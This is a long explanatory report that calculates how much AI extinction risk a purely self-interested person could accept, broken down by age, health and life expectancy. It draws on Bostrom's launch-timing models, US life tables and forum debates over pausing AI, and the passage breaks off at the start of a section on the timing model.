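# How much AI extinction risk a self-interested person could accept, by age, health and life expectancy

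## What is a breakeven catastrophe probability, and who has calculated one?

A breakeven catastrophe probability is the chance of catastrophe at which a person has no preference between launching a dangerous technology now and a stated alternative. Here the technology is transformative AI, which could radically speed up medicine and the economy. Much of the literature calls it AGI (artificial general intelligence) or superintelligence. The catastrophe is that the AI kills everyone. In the simplest version of the calculation, the person cares only about their own future.

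A launch could give such a person decades or centuries of extra life if the AI cured diseases and reversed ageing, but it could also cause a catastrophe that took away the years they would have lived anyway. The breakeven probability, written p*, is the chance of catastrophe at which the expected gain equals the expected loss. The person does better with a launch now than with the alternative only if the real chance of catastrophe is below p*.

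In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. The operation carries a much larger risk of death on a single day but offers many healthier years if it succeeds. The right choice depends on factors such as the patient's tolerance for risk, how much better they would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the Russian roulette one made by Hunt, Yampolskiy and others, because a roulette player who puts the gun down is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day and everyone now alive will die too if nothing changes.

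That last consideration can change the answer considerably. Suppose the patient would live six months on average without treatment and ten years after a successful bypass (both numbers are invented). If the only alternative is no operation, the patient should accept any risk of death up to 95%, because a 5% chance of ten years equals six months on average. Now suppose that a better surgeon, who loses 10% of patients, can operate next month, and that the patient has an 85% chance of living that long. Waiting then gives a 76.5% chance (0.85 × 0.9) of the same ten years, so the most risk the patient should accept today is 23.5%, leaving aside the value of the month itself. The limit falls because the alternative is better, even though the patient's heart and the first surgeon are the same in both calculations.

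The general formula is short. Let G be the value to the person of their future if the launch goes well, and A the value of their future under the alternative, with death in a catastrophe counting as zero. A launch with a chance p of catastrophe is worth (1 − p) × G, and setting this equal to A gives

p* = 1 − A/G.

If the alternative is that nobody ever builds the technology, A is just the rest of an ordinary life. If the alternative is a launch T years later, A has two parts: the ordinary life the person gets during the wait, and then the prize G again, multiplied by the chance of surviving the wait and by the chance that the later launch goes well. For someone who will probably survive the wait, the second part can make A nearly as large as G, and p* drops. So a threshold quoted without its alternative has no definite meaning, and a very high figure and a very low one can both be correct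 for the same person. (All of this treats the launch as one event on one date. Bostrom makes the same simplification, while granting that deployment might well be gradual.)

### Life expectancy, death rates and survival

Both parts of A depend on when the person would otherwise die, and the standard source for that is a life table. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), published by the National Center for Health Statistics, is the newest official one for the United States. It is a period life table, which applies one year's death rates, here those of 2024, age by age to an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns. Of these, 43,776 reach their 85th birthday and live another 293,821 years in total, so the remaining life expectancy at 85 is 6.7 years. Since 10,093 of the group reach 95, an 85-year-old has a 23% chance of living ten more years.

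A period life table assumes that people will face today's death rates, in this case those of 2024, for the rest of their lives. But someone who is 20 now will be 60 in the 2060s and will face the death rates of that time. If ordinary medicine keeps improving, a 20-year-old's remaining life expectancy without transformative AI is longer than the table suggests. Not launching is then somewhat better for them, so their breakeven probability is somewhat lower. The effect is small for an 85-year-old, who has little time to benefit from such progress.

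The death rate, m, is the chance per year of dying at a given moment. At low rates it is almost the same number as the chance of dying within the year. At high rates the two come apart, because the group shrinks as its members die: a constant rate of 1 per year kills 63% of a group in twelve months (1 − e⁻¹), not all of it. To get the survival probability S(T), one adds up the death rate over the whole wait and takes the exponential of minus the total:

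S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ m(t) dt).

When m is constant this becomes e^(−mT), and the average time left is simply 1/m.

For real adults, m rises steeply with age. In the 2024 table, the chance of dying within a year is 0.22% at age 40, 0.88% at 60, 4.6% at 80 and 13.8% at 90, so it doubles roughly every eight years. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this exponential pattern in 1825. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* (2025) fits it to American men of the 2010s as m ≈ 0.000058 × e^(0.085 × age), which rises by nearly 9% with each year of age. The formula matches the data well from about age 40 onwards.

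It is less clear why death rates climb this way. According to *An Evolution-Based Model of Causation for Aging-Related Diseases and Intrinsic Mortality* (2022), no satisfactory explanation had emerged by the end of the twentieth century. *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* (2024) proposes that the pattern arises from how parts of the body depend on one another. The Gompertz law is also not strictly a law. Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, writes that researchers now recognise other patterns in advanced old age, where many studies find death rates rising more slowly than the formula predicts. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* (2019) attributes this slower rise to errors in the data. The dispute matters little for thresholds, since one can read the death rates straight from the table without assuming any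 formula.

Breakeven probabilities are affected by how far a person's life expectancy falls short of what their current death rate would imply. At a constant death rate of 0.1% a year, a person would live another 1,000 years on average, but a 20-year-old has about 59 years left because the rate rises with age. An 85-year-old whose death rate stayed at 9% would have 11 years left on average and a 41% chance of living ten more, but again the rate rises, so the true figures are far lower.

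The gap also explains why Bostrom's models give a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch. Bostrom takes the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year, and assumes that medicine keeps everyone at that rate permanently. People would no longer age but would still die, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Bostrom calls the figure conservative because superintelligence could reduce those deaths too, but it rests on an assumption about a technology that does not exist.

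### Three reference people

Three people with very different prospects make the thresholds concrete.

| Person | Remaining life expectancy (L) | Death rate (m) | Chance of being alive in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 59 years | 0.1% a year | about 99% |
| 85-year-old | 6 years | 9% a year, and rising | about 25% |
| Terminally ill patient | 1 year | 1 per year, constant | close to zero |

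The figures for the first two are rounded, and they fit the official tables reasonably well. For Americans aged 20, Arias and colleagues give 59.7 more years of life on average, a 0.07% chance of dying within the year and a 99.1% chance of surviving ten. At 85, they give 6.7 years and a 7.8% chance of dying within the year for the whole population, and 6.1 years and 9.1% for men, so the reference 85-year-old's figures are closer to those for men. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses death rates from 2023, gives 6.0 years and 9.3% for men of 85, and 7.0 years and 7.2% for women. Ten-year survival at 85 is the most loosely rounded figure, because about 25% is right for women in both tables but the chance for men is only 18 or 19%.

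The terminally ill patient's death rate is a constant 1 per year, chosen as a convenient stand-in for a grave prognosis rather than taken from a table. At that rate, half of such patients die within about eight months, 37% are alive after a year, and about one in 22,000 is alive after ten years.

Bostrom's surgery comparison describes the terminally ill patient's position almost exactly, and the 85-year-old is in a similar position with more time. It fits the 20-year-old much less well over the next ten years, which 99 in 100 will survive. Over that period, a roulette player who can walk away unharmed is a reasonable comparison. Over a whole lifetime it is wrong, because the 20-year-old will also die of old age unless medicine changes radically.

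### Earlier calculations

Bostrom notes that most earlier work on this trade-off took an impersonal perspective, which counts everyone who might ever live. There are fewer calculations from one person's standpoint, and several first appeared as forum posts.

*Critique my Model*, a 2018 post by the creator of the estimation tool Guesstimate, estimated the value of AGI to someone with completely selfish values. Its 90% interval ran from about −300 to 1,600 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health, with negative values representing futures worse than death. The model did not compare this value with that of a world without AGI, so it gives no breakeven probability. Its author later marked it as somewhat outdated after readers' comments.

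Binder (2021) built the first timing model in this line of work. In Bostrom's summary, it trades off the background risk that builds up while waiting against the one-time risk of the launch. Binder modeled humanity's survival, but the same formula works with one person's death rate in place of the extinction rate.

In 2023, contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum compared selfish and altruistic risk tolerance. One example was a choice between a launch today with a 50% chance of extinction and a launch in 70 years with a 1% chance. A 55-year-old will almost certainly die before the later launch, so the earlier one may look attractive to them, but it looks appalling to someone who counts all future generations.

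In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) brought the problem into growth economics by asking when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The answer changes considerably if AI also lowers death rates. Bostrom (2026) then made life expectancy central and added safety progress, impatience and quality of life. In the newest work, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies a timing condition from Binder and Bostrom to a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk from an AI lab. Gan does not include ages or life expectancies, and defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control.

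### Self-interest and the person-affecting view

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist regardless of the choice being made. Like self-interest, this view excludes future generations, but it counts everyone alive, including children. A self-interested 90-year-old with no attachments might accept an enormous risk, but that would give a ten-year-old no reason to accept it.

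Both treat extinction differently from the impersonal view. A purely self-interested person cares about their own chance of dying, so a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse for them than the certain death of a random tenth of humanity. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. Anyone who cares about future generations would find the 10% chance of extinction far worse, because it might leave nobody to have descendants.

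In Bostrom's main models everyone has the same prospects, so self-interest and the person-affecting view recommend the same launch date. The representative person has 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), and faces a constant death rate of 2.5% a year until the launch. Hardly anyone fits that description; the 20-year-old's death rate is 25 times lower, and the 85-year-old's is more than three times higher.

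Bostrom discusses the differences but gives no separate thresholds for each group. He notes that old and ill people are more likely to die before a delayed launch, that young people can wait longer, and that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose. This report therefore calculates thresholds for the three reference people by putting each person's life expectancy and death rate into Bostrom's formulas and related ones. These thresholds share the weaknesses of those formulas. Bostrom advised readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate too much on the specific numbers, and the same advice applies here.

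## How much risk would each person accept if the alternative were never building transformative AI?

If a successful launch ends ageing and only expected years of life count, the healthy 20-year-old could accept a risk of about 96%, and the 85-year-old and the terminally ill patient could each accept more than 99%. If success adds only 20 years to each life, the figures drop to about 25%, 77% and 95%.

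### The now-or-never formula

If nobody ever builds the technology, the alternative A in the general formula is the L years of an ordinary life. The prize G is the V years that follow a successful launch, so a launch with a chance p of catastrophe is worth (1 − p)V years, and the threshold is

p* = 1 − L/V.

The formula gives every year of life equal weight, whether it comes early or late, before or after the launch, and no matter how many years the person has already lived.

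Bostrom calls this a go/no-go model and uses 40 years for L and 1,400 for V. A launch then raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97.1%. In a second, more modest case the launch adds only 20 years, perhaps because AI fails to solve ageing itself. V is then 60 years and the threshold falls to 33.3%. (Bostrom also gives higher thresholds for cases in which life after the launch is better as well as longer.)

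Bostrom's general version, with equal quality of life before and after the launch, is p* = 1 − m1/m, where m is the death rate before the launch and m1 the rate after. This is the same formula if the death rate before the launch is constant. It can be badly wrong for real people, whose death rates change with age. The 20-year-old's current death rate would imply 1,000 years left instead of 59, and so a threshold of only 29%.

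A 20-year-old already has roughly the death rate that a successful launch would give everyone, so the launch would hardly change their chance of surviving the next ten years. Almost all of their gain would come decades later, when they would otherwise have grown old.

### Thresholds for the three people

The table shows the formula's results for the three reference people and, for comparison, Bostrom's representative person. The minimum chance of success is 1 − p*, which equals L/V.

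| Person | Years left without AI (L) | Threshold if V = 1,400 | Minimum chance of success if V = 1,400 | Threshold if the gain is 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 59 | 95.8% | 4.2% (1 in 24) | 25.3% |
| Bostrom's representative person | 40 | 97.1% | 2.9% (1 in 35) | 33.3% |
| 85-year-old | 6 | 99.6% | 0.43% (1 in 233) | 76.9% |
| Terminally ill patient | 1 | 99.9% | 0.07% (1 in 1,400) | 95.2% |

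The thresholds in the 1,400-year column look almost the same, but the minimum chances of success they imply differ a great deal. When V is the same for everyone, that minimum is proportional to the years a person has to lose. The 20-year-old therefore needs a chance of success about ten times as high as the 85-year-old's and 59 times as high as the terminally ill patient's. These ratios would be the same if V were 500 or 5,000 years.

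A launch with a 1% chance of success is worth 14 years to each of them (1% of 1,400). That is more than twice what the 85-year-old has left and 14 times what the patient has left, so both do better with the launch. The 20-year-old would give up 59 years for 14. A difference of four percentage points between thresholds therefore decides whether this gamble is good or terrible.

The patient's figures also assume that a cure arrives as soon as the launch succeeds, which matters far more to someone with a year to live than to anyone else in the table.

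### How much depends on the 1,400 years?

The 1,400-year life expectancy assumes everyone has the death rate of people in their early twenties, and it depends heavily on the age chosen. In the 2024 table of Arias and colleagues, ten-year-olds have the lowest annual death rate, 0.0098%. If medicine kept everyone at that rate, people would live about 10,200 years on average. The rate at 25 gives about 1,060 years, and the rate for men at 20 gives about 970.

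None of this makes much difference for the two people with little time left. If medicine could only hold everyone at the death rate of a 50-year-old, people would live about 257 more years on average. The 85-year-old's threshold would still be 97.7% and the patient's 99.6%, while the 20-year-old's would fall from 95.8% to 77%.

Assuming a life expectancy longer than 1,400 years would barely raise the thresholds. One reader of the forum version of Bostrom's paper complained that the 1,400-year figure looked arbitrary and could as well have been a million. With a million years, the 20-year-old's threshold would be 99.99%, about four points higher than with 1,400. Bostrom agreed that the figure was somewhat arbitrary, but said the purpose was to show that life expectancy goes up even at high levels of risk, because some opponents of AI had claimed or implied the opposite.

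The 1,400-year figure is an average over lives of very different lengths. At a constant death rate, one person in ten would die within about 150 years of the launch and half within 970, while one in twenty would live for more than 4,000. The formula counts every year of those long lives equally. Someone who doubts that their three-thousandth year would matter to them as much as their thirtieth should accept less risk than the table shows.

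### Age matters most when the gain is modest

If a successful launch adds g years to a person's life, V is L + g, and the formula becomes

p* = g / (L + g).

A person would therefore accept a 50% risk if the gain equaled the years they already expect to have left. That means 59 extra years for the 20-year-old, six for the 85-year-old, and one for the patient.

| Years gained | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient | Gap between 20 and 85 (percentage points) |
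|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 45.5% | 83.3% | 38 |
| 20 | 25.3% | 76.9% | 95.2% | 52 |
| 100 | 62.9% | 94.3% | 99.0% | 31 |
| 500 | 89.4% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 9 |

With a gain of 500 years, everyone's present life expectancy is small by comparison, so the thresholds are all near 100%. With a gain of 20 years, the 20-year-old risks 59 years to gain 20, while the 85-year-old risks only six. The gap between their thresholds is widest at a gain of about 19 years (the square root of 59 × 6), which is almost exactly Bostrom's second case. It narrows again for much smaller gains, because nobody should risk much for a few extra months.

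The 85-year-old's 77% is probably too high for the situation Bostrom has in mind. If AI leaves ageing untouched, an extra 20 years would mean that people of 85 live to 111 on average, which is hard to imagine. (Using the 6.7 years of remaining life that Arias and colleagues give for the whole population, instead of six, only lowers the threshold to 75%.) A more even-handed assumption is that better medicine halves everyone's death rate at every age. Under the 2024 life table, a 20-year-old would then gain about seven and a half years and an 85-year-old a little over three. The thresholds become roughly 11% for the 20-year-old, a third for the 85-year-old, and exactly 50% for the terminally ill patient, whose one year becomes two. The three people stay in the same order, but none of them would now accept a risk above 50%.

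So the claim that old people should accept near-certain extinction for the sake of AI medicine holds only if that medicine reverses ageing, because good treatments for today's diseases would not be enough.

### What the 97% figure means

One reader of the forum version took the go/no-go model to imply that a 97% risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Bostrom replied that this phrasing risked being "highly misleading". The model shows only that, under its stated assumptions, launching increases life expectancy up to that level of risk. It leaves out much that matters, including how the gains are distributed and whether extra years become less valuable as they accumulate. The misreading is understandable, since the paper's heading for these thresholds is "Acceptable AI-risk".

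The arithmetic in Bostrom's answer is right. At a 97.1% risk, the representative person would expect 40 years with or without a launch, and at a 50% risk they would expect 700 years from a launch. But the threshold only marks where a launch stops being better than never launching. At a 90% risk, the same person would expect 140 years from a launch instead of 40, and so would prefer it to a permanent ban. They might still be foolish to choose it if a few years of work could reduce the risk to 10%. Several readers also raised the moral question of whether anyone may impose such a gamble on people who have not agreed to it.

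### Why "never" is seldom the real alternative

Bostrom drops the now-or-never choice right after presenting it, because people may be able to delay a launch and use the time to make the AI safer. Most prominent calls to stop AI development also have an end point, at least in principle. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats superintelligence as almost certain doom, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. But Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

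Other proposals make the condition explicit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Hardin (2026) announced an initiative by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute to prohibit superintelligence until it is "reliably safe and controllable". The AI company Anthropic asked for less, writing in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

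A temporary ban could become permanent, which Bostrom lists among the dangers of a pause. He describes two ways this might happen. People may put off a frightening step each time it comes due. Or the people in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and then be replaced by others with the same reasons. Bostrom thinks the risk is greatest under a tightly enforced global prohibition, because development could not continue anywhere else. It is smaller when a leading company merely slows down, since that pause ends once a competitor catches up. If a pause might become permanent, the alternative to launching now is some chance that transformative AI is never built, worth L years, and some chance of a later and safer launch, worth more.

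The 20-year-old's life expectancy of 59 more years without transformative AI leaves out the possibility that researchers defeat ageing some other way. A 10% chance of this happening in time to give them the same 1,400 years would raise that expectancy to about 193 years and lower their threshold from 95.8% to 86%. A 50% chance would lower it to 48%. The 85-year-old and the patient have much less time in which such a discovery could help them. Bostrom accepts that anti-ageing therapies could come from elsewhere but does not estimate how likely they are, an omission to which one reader of the forum version objected.

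For a self-interested person, a launch after their own death is the same as no launch, so whether a pause is effectively permanent depends on how long they would live. Hardly any patients with the terminal prognosis would survive a ten-year pause. Even if the launch after it were perfectly safe, their threshold for a launch today would be 99.9%, the same as against a permanent ban. An 85-year-old has about a 5% chance of reaching 100 at 2024 death rates, so a 15-year pause is close to permanent for them. A 20-year-old has a 60% chance of outliving a 60-year pause.

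## Why do the young accept so little risk when the alternative is building it a few years later?

The 20-year-old could accept a 96% risk if the alternative were never building the technology, but should accept only about 0.2% if the alternative to a launch today is a safe launch in ten years. The 85-year-old's limit drops much less, from over 99% to about 77%, and the terminally ill patient's hardly changes. The 20-year-old's limit drops the most because they are the most likely to live through the wait.

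### The fixed-delay model

Suppose the choice is between a launch today with a risk p and a launch in exactly T years with a lower risk, p_T. The launch today is worth (1 − p)V years. Waiting is worth

A(T) + S(T) × (1 − p_T) × V.

A(T) is the average number of years the person lives during the wait, which is a little less than T because they may die before it ends. The second term is the prize from the later launch. Bostrom uses the same expression in an appendix, with a constant death rate and a risk that falls smoothly over time, to look for the best launch date. With the date fixed, the threshold comes from setting the two options equal:

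p* = 1 − S(T)(1 − p_T) − A(T)/V.

If the later launch is perfectly safe, this becomes

p* = 1 − S(T) − A(T)/V.

The first part, 1 − S(T), is the chance of dying during the wait. The second, A(T)/V, lowers the threshold slightly to account for the ordinary years lived in the meantime. With V at 1,400, ten years of ordinary life lower it by at most 0.7 percentage points, so for anyone old or ill the threshold is very nearly the chance of dying before the later launch. It can never be higher than that chance, however long people would live afterwards.

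The table gives results for the three reference people. The first two rows apply the 2024 death rates of Arias and colleagues year by year, and the patient's row uses the constant rate of 1 per year.

| Person | Safe launch in 1 year | Safe launch in 5 years | Safe launch in 10 years | Safe launch in 30 years | Launch in 10 years with a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.00% | 0.06% | 0.22% | 3.1% | 5.2% |
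| 85-year-old | 7.8% | 40.8% | 76.5% | 99.5% | 77.7% |
| Terminally ill patient | 63.2% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The reference people's rounded death rates (0.1% and 9% a year) give slightly higher one-year figures of 0.03% for the 20-year-old and about 9% for the 85-year-old.

For the 85-year-old, waiting thirty years for AI to be built is the same as never building it, because they would have to live to 115 to see it. Of 100,000 newborn girls in the Social Security Administration's life table for 2022, one is still alive at 112 and none at 113.

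### Why the 20-year-old's figure is close to zero

A ten-year wait gives the 20-year-old a 0.93% chance of dying before the launch and missing the 1,400 years, which is an average loss of 13.1 years. But the 20-year-old also lives almost ten ordinary years during the wait, in addition to the 1,400. The net loss is about 3.1 years, or 0.22% of the 1,400.

For the 85-year-old, the same wait costs 1,077 years on average and gives back six.

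Over a single year, the 20-year-old's gain and loss cancel out completely. Their chance of dying within the year in the 2024 table, 0.0714%, is one in 1,400, exactly the rate that the model assumes after a successful launch. They lose no life expectancy by waiting, so there is nothing to set against even a tiny risk of catastrophe. In Bostrom's constant-rate version the threshold against a safe later launch is

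p* = (1 − e^(−mT)) × (1 − m1/m),

and the last factor is zero when m equals m1.

The exact zero is partly an artifact of the 1,400-year assumption. American women of 20 have a death rate of 0.038%, about half the rate the model assumes after a launch, so the formula gives them a negative threshold, which implausibly implies that even a perfectly safe launch would shorten their lives. If V were far longer than 1,400 years, the credit for ordinary years would vanish, but the 20-year-old's ten-year threshold would still be only 0.93%, up from 0.22%.

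The low threshold for the young depends more on another assumption, that the technology reverses ageing and does not merely stop it. In the model, someone who waits until 50 for the launch can expect the same 1,400 years of life as someone who gets it at 20. If medicine could only hold people at the death rate they had when it arrived, a 20-year-old who waited 30 years could expect only 257 years, based on a 50-year-old's death rate. They would then accept an extinction risk of up to about 80%, instead of 3.1%, to launch today rather than wait 30 years for a perfectly safe launch.

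### When the later launch is also risky

If the later launch still carries some risk, p_T, the threshold rises by S(T) × p_T, the chance of living until that launch times its risk. With a remaining risk of 5%, the 20-year-old's ten-year threshold rises from 0.2% to 5.2%, because a 20-year-old will almost certainly be alive at the later launch. The 85-year-old's threshold rises by about one percentage point, because most people of that age would die before then, and the patient's rises by too little to notice.

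A 20-year-old can therefore accept a high risk today if ten years of work would barely reduce it, but should refuse if that work would reduce it by even a modest amount.

When the risk is high, waiting can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the launch any safer. If launching in ten years would be as risky as launching today, the 20-year-old does better to wait when that risk is above about 24%, because they get ten fairly secure years first and lose very little by receiving the benefits later. For the 85-year-old, the risk would have to be above 99.4%. Among people who think the danger is both large and hard to reduce, the young therefore have a purely selfish reason for delay that the old lack.

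### The price of one year

The same calculation can be put as an exchange rate: how much extra risk is worth taking to bring the launch one year closer? Roughly,

extra risk per year = m × (1 − p_T) − 1/V.

Waiting a year carries a chance m of dying before the launch, which matters only to the extent that the launch would have gone well. It also gives the person one more ordinary year, worth 1/V of the prize, or 0.07 percentage points. The table shows the results for a one-year delay at 2024 death rates.

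| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Extra risk worth taking if the later launch is safe (percentage points) | Extra risk worth taking if the later launch has a 50% risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | 0.00 | none (waiting is better) |
| 40 | 0.22% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.39% | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 0.88% | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 70 | 1.8% | 1.7 | 0.83 |
| 85 | 7.8% | 7.8 | 3.9 |
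| Terminally ill patient | 63% | 63 | 32 |

Most of the patient's risk of dying falls within a year, so it makes more sense to measure their delay in months. Bringing a safe launch forward by one month is worth about eight percentage points of extinction risk to them, roughly what a whole year is worth to the 85-year-old.

The rate depends on the person's age at launch, not their age now. If transformative AI were 40 years away, today's 20-year-old would be 60 by then and would have a 60-year-old's reasons for impatience. This is also why the 20-year-old's thresholds in the first table grow faster than the delay. Tripling the wait from 10 to 30 years multiplies the threshold by 14.

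Delaying AI leads to fewer deaths when ordinary death rates are lower. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, even without an AI launch. A 50-year delay would then lead to about as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years does now.

### "Anyone selfish and over 50 should want acceleration"

In 2025 a forum contributor argued that simple arithmetic should make any purely selfish person support faster progress towards superintelligence, even at a high risk of doom. The contributor gave the example of someone over 50 who puts that risk at about 50%, and reasoned that this person will probably die within 40 years without faster progress, since life-extending technology is unlikely to arrive in time, but would have an even chance of a very long and happy life with it.

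The argument holds easily if the alternative is never launching. A 50-year-old has 32 years left on average, so the now-or-never threshold is 97.7%. But people who decline to accelerate aren't choosing "never", and the threshold is much lower when the alternative is a later launch. If a safe launch is possible in five years, the 50-year-old should accept a risk of at most 1.9% today. That limit rises to 4.8% if the wait is ten years and 35% if it is 30 years, and it reaches 50% at about 35 years.

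Waiting can be the better choice even if ten years of work wouldn't eliminate the risk. If the risk is 50% today, the 50-year-old does better to wait ten years as long as it falls below 47.8% by then, a drop of just over two percentage points.

People replying in the thread made much the same case without the numbers. One commenter wrote that the argument fails for anyone who thinks general AI is plausible within two to five years and superintelligence a year or two after that, because they will probably live to see it anyway and speeding it up mostly adds risk. The original contributor agreed that the conclusion depends on how soon the technology would arrive by default and how much risk acceleration adds, but doubted that most people expect it so soon. Under the commenter's assumptions, the gain from acceleration is so small that a 50-year-old who expects a launch in five years, at a risk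 of about 50%, should accept less than 0.2 percentage points of extra risk to have it in four.

The same commenter mentioned cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. In the model, it has the same effect as a higher chance of surviving the wait, so someone who gave it a 50% chance of working would lose only about half as much from a delay. The commenter suspected that many people think cryonics does not work, and most would presumably give it far less than a 50% chance.

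Another reply was that a 50-year-old could simply enjoy their fifties and roll the dice later, when they had less to lose. It reads like a joke, but it is sound advice in this model as long as waiting makes the launch a little safer. (How long to go on waiting is a separate problem, because the risk and the person's death rate both keep changing.)

The argument does hold for older people. From about age 79, a purely selfish person should prefer a launch today with a 50% risk of extinction to a perfectly safe one in ten years. So the contributor identified a real conflict of interest but set the dividing age almost 30 years too low, at least for delays of the length people usually propose.

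### "Only if each year of delay cuts the risk by 1%"

The other argument appeared in a 2025 comment on the forum post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. The commenter described, and rejected, the view of people who give no weight to future generations. According to the commenter, these people think slowing AI down is worthwhile only if each year of delay reduces the risk of extinction by more than 1%.

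The rule of thumb trades years of delay against extinction risk at a rate that is about right for the world as a whole. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. The rule counts each year of delay as a slightly larger loss than that, and leaves out the small benefit of the ordinary years that everyone else lives in the meantime.

Bostrom's own models justify accepting much more risk to avoid delay. They give the representative person a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which makes avoiding the first year of delay worth about 2.4 percentage points of extinction risk. Applied to the whole world, that rate would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The models therefore overstate how many people would die during a pause, and the overestimate matters most for a pause of a year or two, because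 real death rates start low and climb as people age.

For individuals, a single figure of 1% is badly off in both directions. It fits a person of about 63. It is several times too high for a 40-year-old and about eight times too low for the 85-year-old, and the 20-year-old should pay almost nothing. (Whether a population average is the right guide to policy is a moral question that the arithmetic can't settle.)

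The commenter objected that people who followed the rule consistently would more likely than not cause human extinction within a century, since they would accept at least a 1% chance of it every year. A hundred successive risks of 1% do compound to a 63% chance of catastrophe. Another participant replied that the gambles would not go on for ever, because anyone who wants as many living people as possible to survive for a thousand years has no reason to keep taking such risks unless safety is that hard to achieve. This participant also did not expect many similar trade-offs to remain once the one over AI had been settled. The fixed-delay model likewise includes only one launch and one risk.

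The objection is also weaker if only self-interest counts. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century if nothing changes, so a 63% chance of extinction over that time is not obviously worse for a selfish person than the status quo. The commenter's point was that this risk is appalling to anyone who cares whether humanity continues.

The same commenter also concluded that anyone who ignores future people should commit to a policy with a 50% chance of extinction if it would extend current lives by more than about 35 years. This applies the now-or-never formula to people with about 35 years left. It doesn't follow from the 1% rule, which compares two launch dates. A person could accept that rule and still reject the 50% gamble because a few years' delay would make it much safer.

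The participant who had answered the first objection also argued that the rule allows more caution than it seems to. Even with no weight on future people, it would probably make sense to wait about ten years before building wildly superhuman AI, particularly if developers used controlled AI systems, at or somewhat below the level of top human experts, to reduce deaths in the meantime. The rule would also easily justify heavy spending on safety, since much of it need not delay anything. The participant gave a chance of around 7% that the world would do even as much as the 1% rule justifies. However, the rule would not support the much longer pauses discussed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation.

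Whether that is right depends almost entirely on how fast waiting reduces the risk. A ten-year delay passes the 1% test if it cuts the risk from 30% to 15%, but fails if it cuts the risk only to 25%. The disagreement here is about AI safety research rather than life expectancy.

A third commenter questioned whether AI was the best route to longer lives. The commenter put the AI industry's research spending at around $200 billion a year and spending on biomedical longevity research at less than $10 billion, and said that moving the money to longevity research would bring hardly any risk of extinction. The commenter who had raised the 1% rule disagreed, saying that humanity is not very good at turning money into medical progress on demand. If the third commenter were right, people would be more likely to survive a delay, and every threshold for launching now rather than later would fall.

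### A ten-year pause, worked through

The forum post *Guys I might be an e/acc* (short for effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of faster AI development) compares expected deaths with and without a pause in AI development. It assumes 60 million deaths a year, a population of eight billion, and general AI arriving in 40 years with a 10% chance of killing everyone. A pause would add ten years and halve the risk to 5%. Without the pause, 2.4 billion people die before the launch and the catastrophe kills 800 million on average, for a total of 3.2 billion. With it, the figures are 3 billion and 400 million, for a total of 3.4 billion. The pause therefore results in 200 million more deaths, and the author, who places almost no value on future generations, weakly opposes it.

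Each year of this pause lowers the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, but 0.75% of the population dies during that year, so the pause is expected to lose more lives than it saves.

Readers objected to the method. One asked whether counting deaths meant it would be better for everyone to die now than in a hundred years, and the author more or less accepted that it did. This reader considered ten more years of life for everybody an obvious gain, even if the pause did nothing to prevent extinction. Another suggested counting quality-adjusted life years instead. A third pointed out that the result was a difference of about 6% between two very rough totals, so small errors in the inputs could reverse it. The author agreed that the numbers were too approximate to be of much use, and said the main lesson was how uncertain the case for or against a pause was.

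The fixed-delay model avoids the first objection because it counts years of life, including those lived during the pause. Suppose the choice were between launching today at a 10% risk and launching in ten years at 5%. The 20-year-old, whose threshold is 5.2%, should clearly prefer the pause, while the 85-year-old, whose threshold is 77.7%, should clearly prefer to launch today. The two options are about equal for a 51-year-old.

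On the author's own timeline, though, the launch is 40 years away, so whether the pause is worth it to people depends on how old they will be then. Anyone now 12 or older will be at least 52, which is too old for the pause to be worth it to them. So a pause with the same effect on safety is in the interest of most adults under 50 if the launch is imminent, but of almost no adult now alive if it is 40 years away.

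## When should each person want the launch if safety keeps improving?

If safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year, an 85-year-old does best with a launch once the risk falls to about 46%, and the terminally ill patient once it falls to about 90%. The 20-year-old's threshold starts at about 0.3% but rises with age, so they would wait two or three decades rather than a whole lifetime.

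### The timing model

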